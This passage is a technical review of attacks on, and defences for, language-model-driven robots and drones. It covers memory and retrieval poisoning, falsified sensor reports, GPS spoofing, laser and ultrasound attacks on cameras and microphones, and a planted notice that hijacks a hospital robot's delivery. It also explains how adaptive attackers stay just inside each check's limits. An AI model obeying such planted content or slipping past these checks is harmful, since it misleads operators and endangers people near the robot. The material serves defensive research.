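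A simplified version with one passage per group and a plain vote shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose a robot retrieves ten passages to find out which entrance to use for deliveries. Eight support the east entrance, one supports the west, and one gives no answer. An attacker then replaces two of the ten. At worst, both originals supported the east entrance and both replacements support the west, so each replacement reduces the east entrance's lead by two votes. The lead falls from seven votes to three, and the east entrance still wins by six votes to three.

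More generally, if the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the result survives $m$ replacements whenever

$$v_1 - v_2 > 2m.$$

In this example it survives three replacements, which leave the vote at five to four, but can fail after a fourth. The argument holds for any wording the attacker uses, and no filter can offer the same guarantee.

It depends on $m$ being small. Suppose six of the ten passages came from the same facilities wiki. Someone who steals one editor's password can replace all six, and the vote could become two for the east and seven for the west. The arithmetic is still correct, but the designer allowed for two replacements and one break-in caused six.

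With provenance labels, the system can group everything from one source, so the wiki gets one vote however many pages it supplies. This works only if there are several independent sources. A building with one wiki and one floor map has only two votes, and a second website that copies the wiki adds a vote without adding any evidence. Chen and colleagues also object that there can be no honest majority to protect, because their attack filled the entire selection with planted experiences about 80% of the time.

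Free-form answers complicate the real method, since "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" have to count as votes for the same answer. This is less of a problem for a robot whose questions have fixed answers, such as a room number or the name of an entrance. The method works less well when the answer depends on two entries together, such as a map and a rule about lifts, because the two may end up in different groups. Ten separate model calls are practical before departure but too slow for a robot already in motion.

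### Expiry and rollback

Some false entries will pass all of these checks, so the store needs ways to limit how long they have an effect. Expiry deletes an entry or lowers confidence in it after a set time. If a notice that the lift is out of order expired the same evening, a forged one would mislead the robot for a day at most. Similarly, the probabilities in Singh's memory drift towards being equal for all values when no new reports arrive. The benchmark never triggered this feature, so its usefulness is unknown. It could even help an attacker, because confidence in an old, correct entry would fall while confidence in a recent, false one stayed high.

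Rollback restores an earlier version of the store. It requires a history of changes, which Singh's design keeps by recording each update with its evidence and the probabilities before and after. It also requires finding the entry that caused the trouble. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this as a separate stage called traceback, which traces a bad answer to the texts responsible.

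Deleting that one entry may not be enough. If the memory system has already used it to write summaries, they will still contain the false claim unless the store records which entries they came from, so that they can be found and deleted too. Restoring yesterday's copy of the store also removes the summaries, but it erases everything accurate the robot has learned since.

### True experiences that form a harmful memory

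The cases so far have all involved a false entry to find, but *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an agent can learn something harmful from records that are all true.

Suppose the delivery robot takes a shortcut through the loading bay on ten successful night-time trips. Its memory system condenses these into "the loading bay is a safe shortcut", and the robot drives through at noon among the forklifts. The records are all genuine, but the summary omits that the shortcut was safe at night. Pan and colleagues call it scope poisoning when an attacker causes this deliberately. In selection poisoning, the attacker influences which genuine experiences the system keeps, for example the smooth trips and not the near misses. In path poisoning, the attacker changes the order in which the system processes the same experiences, so a later one may overwrite the lesson of an earlier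 one.

The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a normal and a manipulated version, and Pan and colleagues ran it on six recent models. They counted only questions that a model handled properly both without any memory and with the normally formed memory. An attack succeeded if the manipulated memory then led to the undesirable action. On multiple-choice questions, success rates ranged from 47% to 71% for scope, 52% to 84% for selection and 37% to 95% for order. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate on all three and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest.

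Follow-up tests support the explanation that context gets lost. With a scope-poisoned memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 99% of the situations that the experiences actually covered, but in only 27% of other situations. Building the memory from all the available experiences instead of the attacker's selection raised correct choices from 29% to 96%.

A source cap wouldn't help much here, since the robot's own successful trips would deserve a high rating. Filters do badly for the same reason. A keyword filter had no effect on DeepSeek. The best of five defences, A-MemGuard, cut the attacks' average success rate across the benchmark from 58.8% to 50.6%, mostly by reducing the effect of order from 57% to 21%. It made selection poisoning slightly more effective.

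These are synthetic text scenarios, and Pan and colleagues assume that the attacker can control the selection or the order, which may be difficult in practice. A robot could also form such a memory without an attacker. The results support keeping the original records, with times and conditions attached, and rebuilding summaries from the full set. A designer could go further and bar learned experience from relaxing any safety rule. The robot might then consider the loading bay because of a memory, but could not use that memory to override a rule against entering it at noon.

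### Documents fetched inside the provider's service

All these defences assume that the operator controls the path between the store and the planner. When the planner runs on a provider's computers and calls a search tool there, as in the third attack chain, the operator receives only the finished plan. The operator can't restrict who writes the pages, label them, filter them or divide them into groups, and can't roll back because there is no local copy of what the model read. Chen and colleagues mention memory hosted by an outside retrieval service as a realistic setting for their attack, but they tested no defence for it, and there seem to be no published measurements of one.

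If the operator switches off the provider's search and memory features and does every lookup on the robot's own server, all the checks above apply again. But the provider has to allow this and honour the setting.

If the robot needs live information from the provider's tools, the operator could ask the provider for a copy of every page the model read, with its address and the time it was read. A list of citations is weaker evidence, since a page can influence a plan without being cited. The operator would get even a complete record only after the model had read the pages, but could still reject a plan before the robot moves. The operator also has to trust the provider to supply a complete record.

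Another possible check is to request two plans, one with search and one without, and compare them. If only the plan made with search goes through the loading bay, the model probably chose that route because of something it read. Language models' output varies from run to run, so many differences would be harmless, and comparing the plans doesn't show whether a page was forged or was a genuine closure notice.

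The operator can still limit which parts of the plan the robot uses. The robot's server can take the coordinates of room 214 from its own map and the permitted areas from a signed mission, and ignore any values the plan gives for them. A hostile page could then change the order of the stops or make the planner abandon the task, but it couldn't change the room's coordinates.

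## Testing sensor reports against physics and independent predictions

A robot can look up the position of room 214 on its own map, but it has to measure anything that changes during a mission, such as its battery charge or the distance to the nearest obstacle. Source ratings and write permissions don't help much here, because the sensor that supplies a value is often its only source. Unlike documents, however, measurements have to obey physics and agree with one another. Ordinary code can therefore look for contradictions, such as a drone's battery gaining charge in mid-air or its position moving a kilometre in a second, before a report reaches the planner.

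### Three drones and twenty ground sensors

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. In simulation, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, schedules three drones that collect data from twenty ground sensors. The drones fly fixed routes 100 metres above a square field 100 metres wide. Every five seconds the model assigns each drone a sensor, and a mission lasts 30 of these rounds. The setup follows a swarm architecture from *LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms* (Emami, Taheri and colleagues, 2026).

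The planner can't observe the sensors directly, so it relies on a report with three numbers for each one: the backlog (up to 60 data packets waiting for collection), the remaining energy (up to 50 joules) and the path loss, which is how much the radio signal weakens between the sensor and a drone. Path loss is in decibels, and every additional 10 decibels means a tenfold weakening. A sensor looks urgent if it has a large backlog, little energy and low path loss.

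In a priority manipulation attack, an attacker falsifies these numbers to promote some sensors and hide the ones that most need a visit. The attacker multiplies a promoted sensor's backlog by the attack strength $\kappa$, divides its energy and path loss by $\kappa$, and does the reverse for a hidden sensor. Homaei and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 3. The falsified report still passes a format check. Without defences, the attack raised the average loss per mission from 39.9 packets to 125.0.

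The attack success rate in this study is the share of rounds in which all three drones go exactly where the attacker wants. Without defences it was 6.6%, far above the one in 8,000 rounds expected from a random schedule. The rate doesn't count rounds in which the attacker diverts only one or two drones.

An earlier test of the same attack reported that losses rose 14.2-fold, compared with 3.1-fold here. When Homaei and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple fixed scheduler, losses rose 13.8-fold. The 14.2-fold figure therefore probably reflects a scheduler that follows the reported numbers more greedily, rather than a stronger attack.

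### An attacker who gains one capability at a time

Homaei and colleagues tested the layered defence by making the attacker more capable at each step, so that each check faced someone who could already get past the previous one. A common alternative is to switch off one layer at a time and repeat the same attack, but that would have been uninformative here because the first check stops a simple attacker completely, leaving no attacks to test the later ones.

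| Attacker | New capability | Numbers falsified | What still constrains the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacker | Can alter reports on their way to the planner | All three | Signature and counter |
| Compromised perception module | Holds the signing key and knows the permitted ranges | All three | Predictions of path loss and energy |
| Informed attacker | Also knows about the predictions | Backlog only | Queue rule |
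| Adaptive attacker | Also knows the queue rule and the limits on schedules | Backlog and path loss | Only the size of lie that the checks tolerate |

The informed attacker does not tamper with path loss or energy because the system can calculate both itself, but the system has no other measurement of the backlog.

### A signature, a counter and a physical range

The first check uses a message authentication code, a short string that a program calculates from a message and a secret key. The perception module attaches one to every report, and a program on the planner's side repeats the calculation with the same key. If anyone has changed the report on the way, the two strings differ. The calculation is

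$$\text{tag} = \text{MAC}_k(\text{report},\ t,\ c),$$

where $k$ is the key, $t$ is the number of the round and $c$ is a counter that only goes up. Without the last two, an attacker could record a genuine report and send it again later, when it is no longer true.

This check rejected every report that the network attacker altered, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and cut the attack success rate from 6.6% to 0.1%. (Missions still went badly, because the system replaced each rejected report with an old one.)

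A valid signature proves where a report came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the report is true. An attacker who has taken over the perception module can sign any numbers they like. An attacker who interferes with a sensor from outside doesn't need the key, because the module will measure the wrong value and sign it as usual.

The system therefore also checks that each number is physically possible. For path loss, the smallest possible value belongs to a sensor directly below a drone with a clear line of sight, and the largest to a sensor in the opposite corner of the field with something in the way:

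$$\ell_{\min} = 20\log_{10}\frac{4\pi H}{\lambda} + \eta_{\text{clear}}, \qquad \ell_{\max} = 20\log_{10}\frac{4\pi\sqrt{H^2+2D^2}}{\lambda} + \eta_{\text{blocked}}.$$

Here $H$ is the drone's height, $D$ is the width of the field, $\lambda$ is the radio wavelength, and the two $\eta$ terms are extra losses with a clear and a blocked path. The results are 73.44 and 97.21 dB. At most, then, an attacker can multiply a path loss by

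$$\frac{97.21}{73.44} = 1.324$$

before it becomes impossible. An increase of 32% sounds modest, but decibels are logarithmic, and the 23.8 dB between the two limits correspond to a signal about 240 times weaker. Homaei and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio has no physical meaning of its own.

Genuine readings contain noise, and many sensors are close to the lower limit, so applying the range strictly would have rejected 23% of genuine path-loss readings. The researchers widened the range by 1.75 dB at each end, which removed the false alarms and raised the largest possible multiplier to 1.38.

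An attacker who scaled every number by the same factor could use a factor of only about 1.019 on average without failing the range check, because some sensor is nearly always close to one of its limits. But an attacker who knows the ranges can trim each number separately to fit. In the tests with $\kappa = 3$, the compromised module kept path loss inside its range while tripling the reported backlog of promoted sensors and cutting their reported energy to a third. The range check rejected none of these reports, and losses were statistically the same as with no defence.

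The ranges are weakest at the low end because zero is a valid value for both backlog and energy. An attacker can make a congested sensor look idle, or a healthy one look nearly out of energy, without reporting an impossible value.

### Predicting path loss from geometry and energy from past service

The second check compares the report with calculations that don't depend on the perception module. The drones' routes and the sensors' positions are fixed before the mission, so the system can calculate what the path loss should be in any round. It rejects the report if, for any sensor $n$,

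$$|\hat\ell_n(t) - \ell_n^{\text{geo}}(t)| > 1.877 \text{ dB},$$

where $\hat\ell_n$ is the reported value and $\ell_n^{\text{geo}}$ is the calculated one.

Homaei and colleagues based the threshold on the noise in genuine readings. They assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 dB and wanted a false alarm in no more than 1% of rounds. With twenty sensors, the largest error has to stay below the threshold in 99% of rounds. For normally distributed errors, this requires a threshold of 3.479 standard deviations, or 1.740 dB. Runs without an attack gave 1.787 dB, and the researchers added a 5% margin.

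An attacker who divides a path loss of 73.44 dB by $\kappa$ changes it by $73.44(1 - 1/\kappa)$ dB. This exceeds the threshold once

$$\kappa > \frac{73.44}{73.44 - 1.877} = 1.026.$$

Larger path losses cross the threshold at smaller scaling factors, so 1.026 is the worst case. The measurements agreed with the calculation. When an attack began, the check detected 10% of reports scaled by 1.01, 77% of those scaled by 1.02, and all of those scaled by 1.026 or more.

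Energy follows from service history. A sensor spends a fixed amount of energy on each packet it sends and a little more on staying awake, so its energy should be

$$e_n(t) \approx \hat e_n(t-1) - \epsilon_{\text{send}}\,\mu_n(t-1) - \epsilon_{\text{idle}},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the number of packets that a drone collected in the previous round. In the simulation, a full collection of 24 packets costs 8.4 joules and a round of waiting costs 0.05. A sensor that reported 40 joules and then sent 24 packets should next report about 31.55.

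An attacker could falsify the readings by a tiny amount each round, so the system also compares the latest energy with the value from five rounds earlier. A drift of 0.05 joules per round is too small to distinguish from noise in a single comparison, but over five rounds it adds up to 0.25 joules, just above the 0.246 joules that could be due to noise.

Together these comparisons rejected every falsified report from the compromised module and cut the attack success rate from 7.0% to 0.2%. The perfect rejection rate is a little misleading as a measure of detection, because only about one rejection in fifteen was due to the falsehood in the current report. The others followed from earlier rejections, after which the system was working with substituted values.

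Each of the three comparisons stayed within its 1% target for false alarms, but together they raised false alarms in 1.22% of rounds. If false alarms are independent across rounds, about 31% of 30-round missions would have at least one.

Using signature and physics checks together also helps diagnose problems. A physically plausible report with a bad signature suggests a fault or an attack on the network. If the signature is good but the report is physically impossible, that suggests the perception module or its sensors are compromised.

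### Checking that the queue adds up

No second instrument measures the backlog, but packets can't appear or vanish without a reason. The backlog after a visit must equal the backlog before it, minus the packets a drone collected, plus the packets that arrived in the meantime. The system can rearrange this to find how many arrivals two successive reports imply:

$$\hat\alpha_n(t-1) = \hat q_n(t) - \max\{\hat q_n(t-1) - \mu_n(t-1),\ 0\}.$$

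In the simulation, at most 4 packets arrive at a sensor each round, so a result below 0 or above 4 means something is wrong.

Suppose a sensor has 30 packets waiting, a drone collects 24 and 3 more arrive, leaving 9. An attacker who doubles the reported backlog sends 60 and then 18. If 60 packets were waiting and the drone took 24, at least 36 should remain, so a report of 18 implies −18 arrivals, which is impossible.

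In general, an attacker who keeps multiplying the backlog by $\kappa$ makes the implied arrivals equal to $\kappa\alpha - (\kappa - 1)\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the true number. To keep this from going negative after a visit, the attacker needs

$$\kappa \le \frac{\mu}{\mu - \alpha} \le \frac{24}{24 - 4} = 1.2.$$

The check therefore detects any inflation above 20% the first time a drone serves the sensor. If no drone serves it, the implied arrivals are $\kappa\alpha$, which exceeds the limit as soon as 4 packets arrive in one round, as happens in about 26% of rounds. The start of an attack is easier to detect because the reported backlog jumps. For a sensor with 21 packets waiting, a jump of about 6% is enough to exceed the limit.

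| Inflation of the backlog | Caught when the attack starts | Caught in each later round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 59% |
| 10% | 85% | 62% |
| 15% | 100% | 65% |
| 50% | 100% | 89% |
| 200% ($\kappa = 3$) | 100% | 100% |

The row without inflation is the false-alarm rate, from 580 comparisons.

In the full missions, the informed attacker inflated the backlog of promoted sensors by only about 0.5%, to stay within the queue rule, and did no measurable damage. The result was the same when the researchers switched the rule off, but the attacker apparently still kept to it. These missions therefore don't show how much harm a bolder attacker would have done without the rule. The table above is better evidence that the rule works.

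The rule depends on an accurate count of collected packets, so that count must be isolated from the perception module being checked. The drones produce it from their own delivery receipts and send it over a separate link, which the module can't alter even if it is compromised. Otherwise, in the example above, an attacker who doubled the backlog could also evade the check by claiming that the drone had collected 45 packets instead of 24. The implied arrivals would then be $18 - (60 - 45) = 3$, the true number.

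The formula also seems to let an attacker understate a sensor's backlog. Suppose an attacker reports half of a congested sensor's true backlog from the start of the mission. Until a drone visits, the reported queue grows at half the true rate, so its growth always stays between 0 and 4 packets per round. A visit would expose the false report, but the attacker understates the backlog to prevent one. The proofs in the paper cover only inflated backlogs. A separate rule that forces a visit to any neglected sensor would limit the damage.

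### What still gets through

The adaptive attacker knows all the limits and stays inside them. To find the most harmful false report that would pass the checks, Homaei and colleagues ran a second copy of the planner and tried eight candidates in every round, which took 6,960 model calls across all the missions. Average losses were only 8% higher than in an undefended mission without an attack, and in 14 of the 30 missions the search did less damage than a simpler version of the same attack. In two missions, however, it caused the loss of an extra 47 and 57 packets, and the safety rules on schedules triggered no repairs in either.

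An attack on the planner's memory also went unnoticed. The researchers inserted a forged record of a past decision but left the live report unchanged, so the attack did not trigger the input checks. The attacker got the schedule they wanted in 1.6% of rounds, the highest rate of any attack against the full set of defences, but losses did not rise.

The whole defence, including the parts that deal with schedules, adds only 0.1255 milliseconds to a five-second cycle, so speed is not an obstacle. The three input checks account for about 0.096 milliseconds of that. With 1,000 sensors and 50 drones, the total was about 3 milliseconds. None of these checks uses a language model, so persuasive wording in a report can't affect their results.

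### Why the limits are so tight in this simulation

The range check looks more effective in this small field than it would in a larger one. If the field were 2 kilometres wide instead of 100 metres, the largest possible path loss would be 121.48 dB, and an attacker could change a reading by 48 dB without leaving the range. The comparison with geometry would then have to detect nearly all the false readings.

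That comparison depends on knowing how noisy the readings are and how accurate the prediction is. With noise of 1 dB instead of 0.5, the detection limit rises from 1.024 to 1.050, before the safety margin. Errors in the prediction matter even more. The simulation uses the same formula to generate the path loss and to predict it, so noise is the only source of error. Trees, walls and wet ground would make the prediction less accurate. According to the paper's formula, a prediction error with a standard deviation of 4 dB would let an attacker change a reading by 14 dB, a factor of about 25 in signal strength.

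The queue rule needs a known limit on arrivals. Some real sensors record almost nothing for days and then produce a burst, for example when an earthquake starts. If 20 packets could genuinely arrive in one round, the guaranteed limit on inflation would rise from 1.2 to

$$\frac{24}{24-20} = 6.$$

If nobody knew the limit at all, an attacker could inflate a backlog slightly and go undetected as long as no drone visited the sensor.

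The attackers in this study also worked only in software, changing numbers in reports without disturbing the radio link or the sensors.

### Checking a satellite position against other evidence

The path-loss prediction assumes that each drone is following its flight plan. If a false satellite signal pulled a drone off its route, the system would reject genuine path-loss readings because they didn't match the prediction. The system therefore needs to check each drone's position separately.

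Attackers can imitate GPS signals because the signals are weak and follow a published structure. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur cites estimates by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that GPS spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights.

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) describes a detector that checks the radio signal itself. It measures the strength of the received signal and the distortion that appears when a false signal competes with a genuine one. In more than 900,000 tests on over 25 sets of real radio data, the detector raised an alarm in every attack, with a false-alarm rate below 0.6% on a single channel.

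*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes a method that closely resembles the path-loss prediction. Satellites are spread across the sky, so an antenna should receive their signals at different strengths depending on which way it points. If the strengths are unnaturally alike, the signals probably come from one transmitter. The receiver needs no extra hardware for this.

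Other checks compare the GPS position with readings from a different sensor. *Dynamic Selection Techniques for Detecting GPS Spoofing Attacks on UAVs* describes how a drone can calculate its acceleration from successive GPS positions and compare it with the acceleration measured by its inertial sensor. A drone can also photograph the ground and compare the picture with a satellite image of its reported location, according to *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs*. Drones in a swarm can compare their GPS positions with the pattern of radio connections between them, as in *GNN based GPS spoofing detection for cellular connected UAV swarm*. An excellent direct link between two drones whose GPS positions are far apart suggests that at least one of the positions is wrong.

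Slow attacks are the hardest to catch. *Early Detection of Spoofing Threats and Network Resilience Prediction in Drones* notes that signal-based methods struggle with false positions that drift gradually and stay below the detection threshold. Comparing accelerations has the same weakness. Suppose the system tolerates a difference of $a$ between the two accelerations. An attacker who stays just below it for a time $t$ can move the apparent position by

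$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05 m/s² (an invented figure), this is 90 metres after one minute. Adding up the differences over time helps, as it did for the ground sensors' energy, but an inertial sensor's own errors also accumulate. The photograph of the ground doesn't have this problem, but it needs daylight and recognisable terrain.

### OrbitGuardNet and the difference between injected and broadcast signals

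OrbitGuardNet, a 2026 system described by Homaei and colleagues, detects false satellite signals in drone swarms that use BeiDou, the Chinese satellite navigation system. It combines two kinds of neural network with a language model and a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts a drone's next position from its previous motion. An unusually large difference between the predicted position and the one from the satellite receiver, called the residual, suggests a false signal. The detector performed well in simulations and in flights with three drones.

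During those flights, however, the researchers injected the false satellite data in software instead of broadcasting it. The tests used real drones but skipped the part of an attack in which a false radio signal reaches the antenna and the receiver has to choose between it and the genuine one.

This could make the results look better or worse than they should. A broadcast attack might fail to capture the receiver, or capture only some of the drones. It might also leave traces that a detector could use, such as the distortion that Wesson and colleagues measured. On the other hand, false positions written by a program may follow a neater pattern than those from a real attack, and a neural network could learn to recognise that pattern instead of the attack. A software test can reasonably show that the residual grows when the position is wrong, but not how often the detector would catch an attacker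 using a transmitter.

The same limitation applies to a detector described in Uncrewed Systems' *Securing GNSS with AI*. Its developers tested it on 30,000 simulated flight segments, half of which had position errors of 10 to 100 metres. Tests with radio equipment were still under way.

Building physics into a detector seems to improve its performance on unfamiliar attacks. AlphaGalileo's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* reports that one physics-guided detector kept more than 92.7% of its accuracy on ten scenarios absent from its training. The best ordinary neural network in the comparison did 9.4% worse.

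### Obstacles have no arrival limit

A program can also partly predict a laser scanner's measurements. If the delivery robot drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and scans ten times a second, the wall should be 10 centimetres closer in each scan. A false wall that stays exactly 2 metres ahead as the robot moves would fail this test. The wheel sensors supply the speed, so the check uses evidence from outside the scanner.

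But an attacker who can see the robot move could bring the false wall closer at the right rate. The surroundings are also less predictable than a queue of packets, where no more than 4 can arrive in a round. A person can step out of a doorway at any moment, so a robot that rejected every unexpected obstacle would be dangerous. The wall test catches only crude fakes, and the robot needs a camera or a second scanner to check whether other obstacles are real.

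Attacks in lidar tests can also be injected through software. Dorzhiev's fabricated obstacles, for example, were messages on the robot's internal network. Writing messages directly avoids a problem that attacks using light face, which Liu and colleagues call physical realisability in their survey of attacks and defences. An attack using light must still work as the viewing angle, distance and lighting change and as other objects get in the way.

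### Physical attacks on cameras and microphones

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, in software and on a real robot. The camera attacks use lasers, projected light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound to blind the camera, or to blur the image, cut it up, or add patterns or coloured stripes. The microphone attacks, which people nearby cannot hear, drown out the operator's speech or add an unwanted command.

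Lu and colleagues tested the attacks on four vision-language-action models. They first imitated the attacks in a simulator on four sets of tasks, with the camera attacks at three strengths. They then directed physical signals at the cameras and microphone of a real robot arm as it picked up and placed blocks, with ten trials for each combination of attack and model.

The results below are task success rates, so a low number means the attack worked. The simulated figures are averages over the four task sets, with the camera attacks at full strength.

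| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8/10 | 94% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 0/10 | 53% | 0/10 |
| Projected light | 93% | 1/10 | 91% | 1/10 |
| Coloured stripes, electromagnetic | 96% | 0/10 | 93% | 6/10 |
| Cut-up image, electromagnetic | 66% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Coloured stripes, laser | 83% | 0/10 | 76% | 3/10 |
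| Blur, ultrasound | 45% | 0/10 | 61% | 1/10 |
| Speech drowned out | 62% | 7/10 | 18% | 0/10 |
| Added speech | 2% | 0/10 | 78% | 9/10 |

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the physical results agreed closely with the simulation for the microphone attacks but often not for the camera attacks, although they describe the agreement as close. Projected light had little effect on either model in the simulator, yet each completed only one task in ten on the real arm. Electromagnetic stripes did not appear to affect OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator, but they made it fail every time on the real arm.

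The cause isn't clear. The physical signals may have disturbed the images more than the simulated ones did. The models may also have been more fragile on the real arm, because the researchers had only an hour of recorded demonstrations to adapt them to it. With only ten trials, even a result of 0/10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. But nearly all the camera results differ in the same direction, and anyone relying on the simulator would have badly underestimated the danger to these two models.

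Some failures on the real arm were more serious than an unfinished task. The gripper let go of objects, the arm hit things, and in some cases it picked up the wrong object or moved erratically.

The added speech made OpenVLA-OFT follow the attacker's command in nearly every trial, while π0 mostly continued its original task. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that helps it follow instructions. Lu and colleagues suspect that π0 and a related model had partly memorised which actions go with which scene. Such memorisation would protect them against false commands, but most designers wouldn't want it.

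### Training against attacks and checking the image first

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu and colleagues defend the models with adversarial training, mixing attacked images with clean ones so that they make up 30% of the training data. OpenVLA, the weakest of the four models, benefited most. Medium-strength simulated blur had reduced its success to zero or nearly zero on all four sets of tasks. After training, it succeeded in 57%, 67%, 46% and 8% of trials under the same blur. Projected light remained a problem, and on the longest tasks, success under this attack fell slightly after training, from 14.0% to 11.8%.

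The training included all six of the camera attacks used in the test, so the result shows only that the models can adapt to attacks they were trained on. It doesn't support the paper's claim of robustness to unfamiliar disturbances. The published results for the defence come from the simulator, which had already predicted the real arm's behaviour poorly, and they don't cover the microphone attacks.

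Checks like those for the drone swarm might help here as well, because they examine the data before it enters the network. They don't require a separate planner or a readable scene description. Signing the images would achieve nothing against a laser or a projector, since the camera would sign the disturbed image. A prediction could do more. The arm's joint sensors show where its gripper is, so a program can calculate where the gripper should appear in the image:

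$$\lVert p_{\text{seen}} - p_{\text{predicted}}(\theta) \rVert \le \tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the joint angles, $p$ is a position in the image and $\tau$ is the tolerated error. If a laser blinds the camera, the gripper disappears from the image. If interference cuts the image up, the gripper may be in the wrong place. Either would fail the check. Lu and colleagues did not test anything of this kind, so how well it would work is unknown.

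Such a check would probably miss a projected pattern that changes only the block's appearance. The joint angles contain no information about where the block is, just as the drones' flight plan contains none about how many packets are waiting. A second camera at a different angle would help only if the projected light didn't also reach it. A touch sensor in the gripper would be less vulnerable to light, but it can't detect anything until the arm has moved.

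## Recording the source of each value and authorising each action

A robot with accurate sensor data and a safe route can still carry out a task that nobody approved. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to carry a medicine package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 by 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a change of plan and writes a route to Station 103.

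The new route keeps to the speed limit and avoids every obstacle, so a physical safety gate would approve it. But the operator approved Station 101, and the notice could be genuine, out of date or planted. Chepuri and Srivastava call an attack safety-compliant mission hijacking when the robot can execute the plan, each action is physically safe, and at least one action is outside the mission. The definition also covers an arm that carefully picks up the wrong container and a robot that films an office when its task needs only navigation.

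AuthGuard-R is an authorisation gate for these cases. It lets the planner propose anything, but only someone with a signing key can change what the robot is allowed to do.

### Turning a request into a signed mission

A program can't compare a proposed action with an ordinary sentence, so a mission compiler first turns the operator's request into a record with fixed fields. The compiler may use a language model to suggest the values. Ordinary code then checks the form of every field, and the operator reads and confirms the result. If an important field is missing or vague, the system requests clarification. For example, "Bring the package to the office" doesn't become a mission until someone specifies which package and which office.

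For the medicine delivery, the record would look roughly like this:

```
robot:        this robot's identifier
actions:      navigate, carry
object:       package P1
from, to:     Pharmacy Desk A, Nurse Station 101
regions:      public corridor
sensors:      obstacle sensors only
valid until:  14:30
version:      1, with a one-time number
```

The robot may do only what the record grants, so it may not film, enter an office or swap the package. The operator signs the record with a secret key $sk$:

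$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{tag} \,\|\, \text{Encode}(M))\big).$$

$\text{Encode}$ writes the mission $M$ as a string of bytes, always in the same way, and the hash function $H$ condenses that string into a short fingerprint. The tag is a fixed label that prevents anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as a signature on a mission. Producing the signature requires the operator's secret key, but anyone with the operator's public key can check it. The simulated drone swarm instead used one shared key to sign and check its sensor reports.

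### Rules for which source may set which field

During the delivery, the planner receives new values from many places. AuthGuard-R labels each one with its source, and a fixed policy determines what each source may change.

| Source | Permitted effect |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or update ordinary mission fields |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
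| Trusted state estimator | Update measured state, such as the robot's position |
| Camera text, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Inform the planner, but change no mission field |
| Planner | Propose actions |

These rules apply to individual fields because one prompt can contain a signed order, the words on a notice and the planner's own earlier reasoning. A single trust score for the whole prompt would be too high for the notice or too low for the order. Liu and colleagues recommend similar records for robots in general, with a timestamp and evidence of integrity added to each item. They would also require independent verification before another robot's claim can change a shared picture of the world.

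A source label is difficult to keep attached to a value that has passed through a language model. When the planner writes "Station 103", nothing in the output shows where the number came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system in which a software agent reports the source of each argument, but the system does not rely fully on those reports. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats such self-declared records as the weakest kind. Records that the surrounding software writes during execution are more reliable, but they show only that the planner received the notice, not that the notice affected its decision.

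In the AuthGuard-R experiments, the test program assigned the labels, so the experiments leave open how a real system would assign them. A real system could treat every value from the planner as the planner's own unless it matches the signed mission. That would be enough for a mission with one destination, but if the mission listed both stations as acceptable, the notice could determine which one was used, because either would match.

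### From a proposed action to a decision

Planners propose actions as tool calls, Python code or free text. A normaliser converts each proposal into a standard record of the action type, object, start, destination, numerical limits, tool and sources. It must reject a proposal with a missing or ambiguous field and never guess, for example by replacing an unknown package with the nearest one.

The gate then checks that the operator's certificate and signature are valid, the mission has not expired, and nobody has already completed or revoked it. It compares the robot's identity with the one in the mission, so a permission for a small delivery robot won't work on a stronger machine. Next it checks the action, including its object, destination, region, limits and sources. Riskier actions may need a second approval or a set number of signatures. The planner can't lower these requirements by describing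 an action more mildly, because the gate calculates the risk from the normalised record.

The action $a$ is authorised under mission $M$, in state $s$ and at time $t$, only if all $m$ conditions hold:

$$\text{Auth}(M,a,s,t) = C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \dots \wedge C_m.$$

The controller acts only if a separate safety gate also accepts:

$$\text{Exec}(M,a,s,t) = \text{Auth}(M,a,s,t) \wedge \text{Safe}(s,a).$$

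The gate logs each decision together with a hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry alters every later hash. An attacker could still replace the whole log, so the system periodically signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere. This provides the tamper-evident record that Nagaraja and colleagues found missing from their robot architecture. Such protection still seems unusual, since none is reported for the tracing systems that Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared.

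### Station 103 with and without a signed update

When the hospital robot's planner proposes taking package P1 to Station 103, most of the checks pass. The signature is valid, the time is before 14:30, the robot and package are the right ones, and the route stays in the public corridor. But the signed destination is Station 101, and Station 103 comes from camera text, which is not allowed to set the destination. The gate rejects the action and returns a reason, and the robot can stop and ask the operator.

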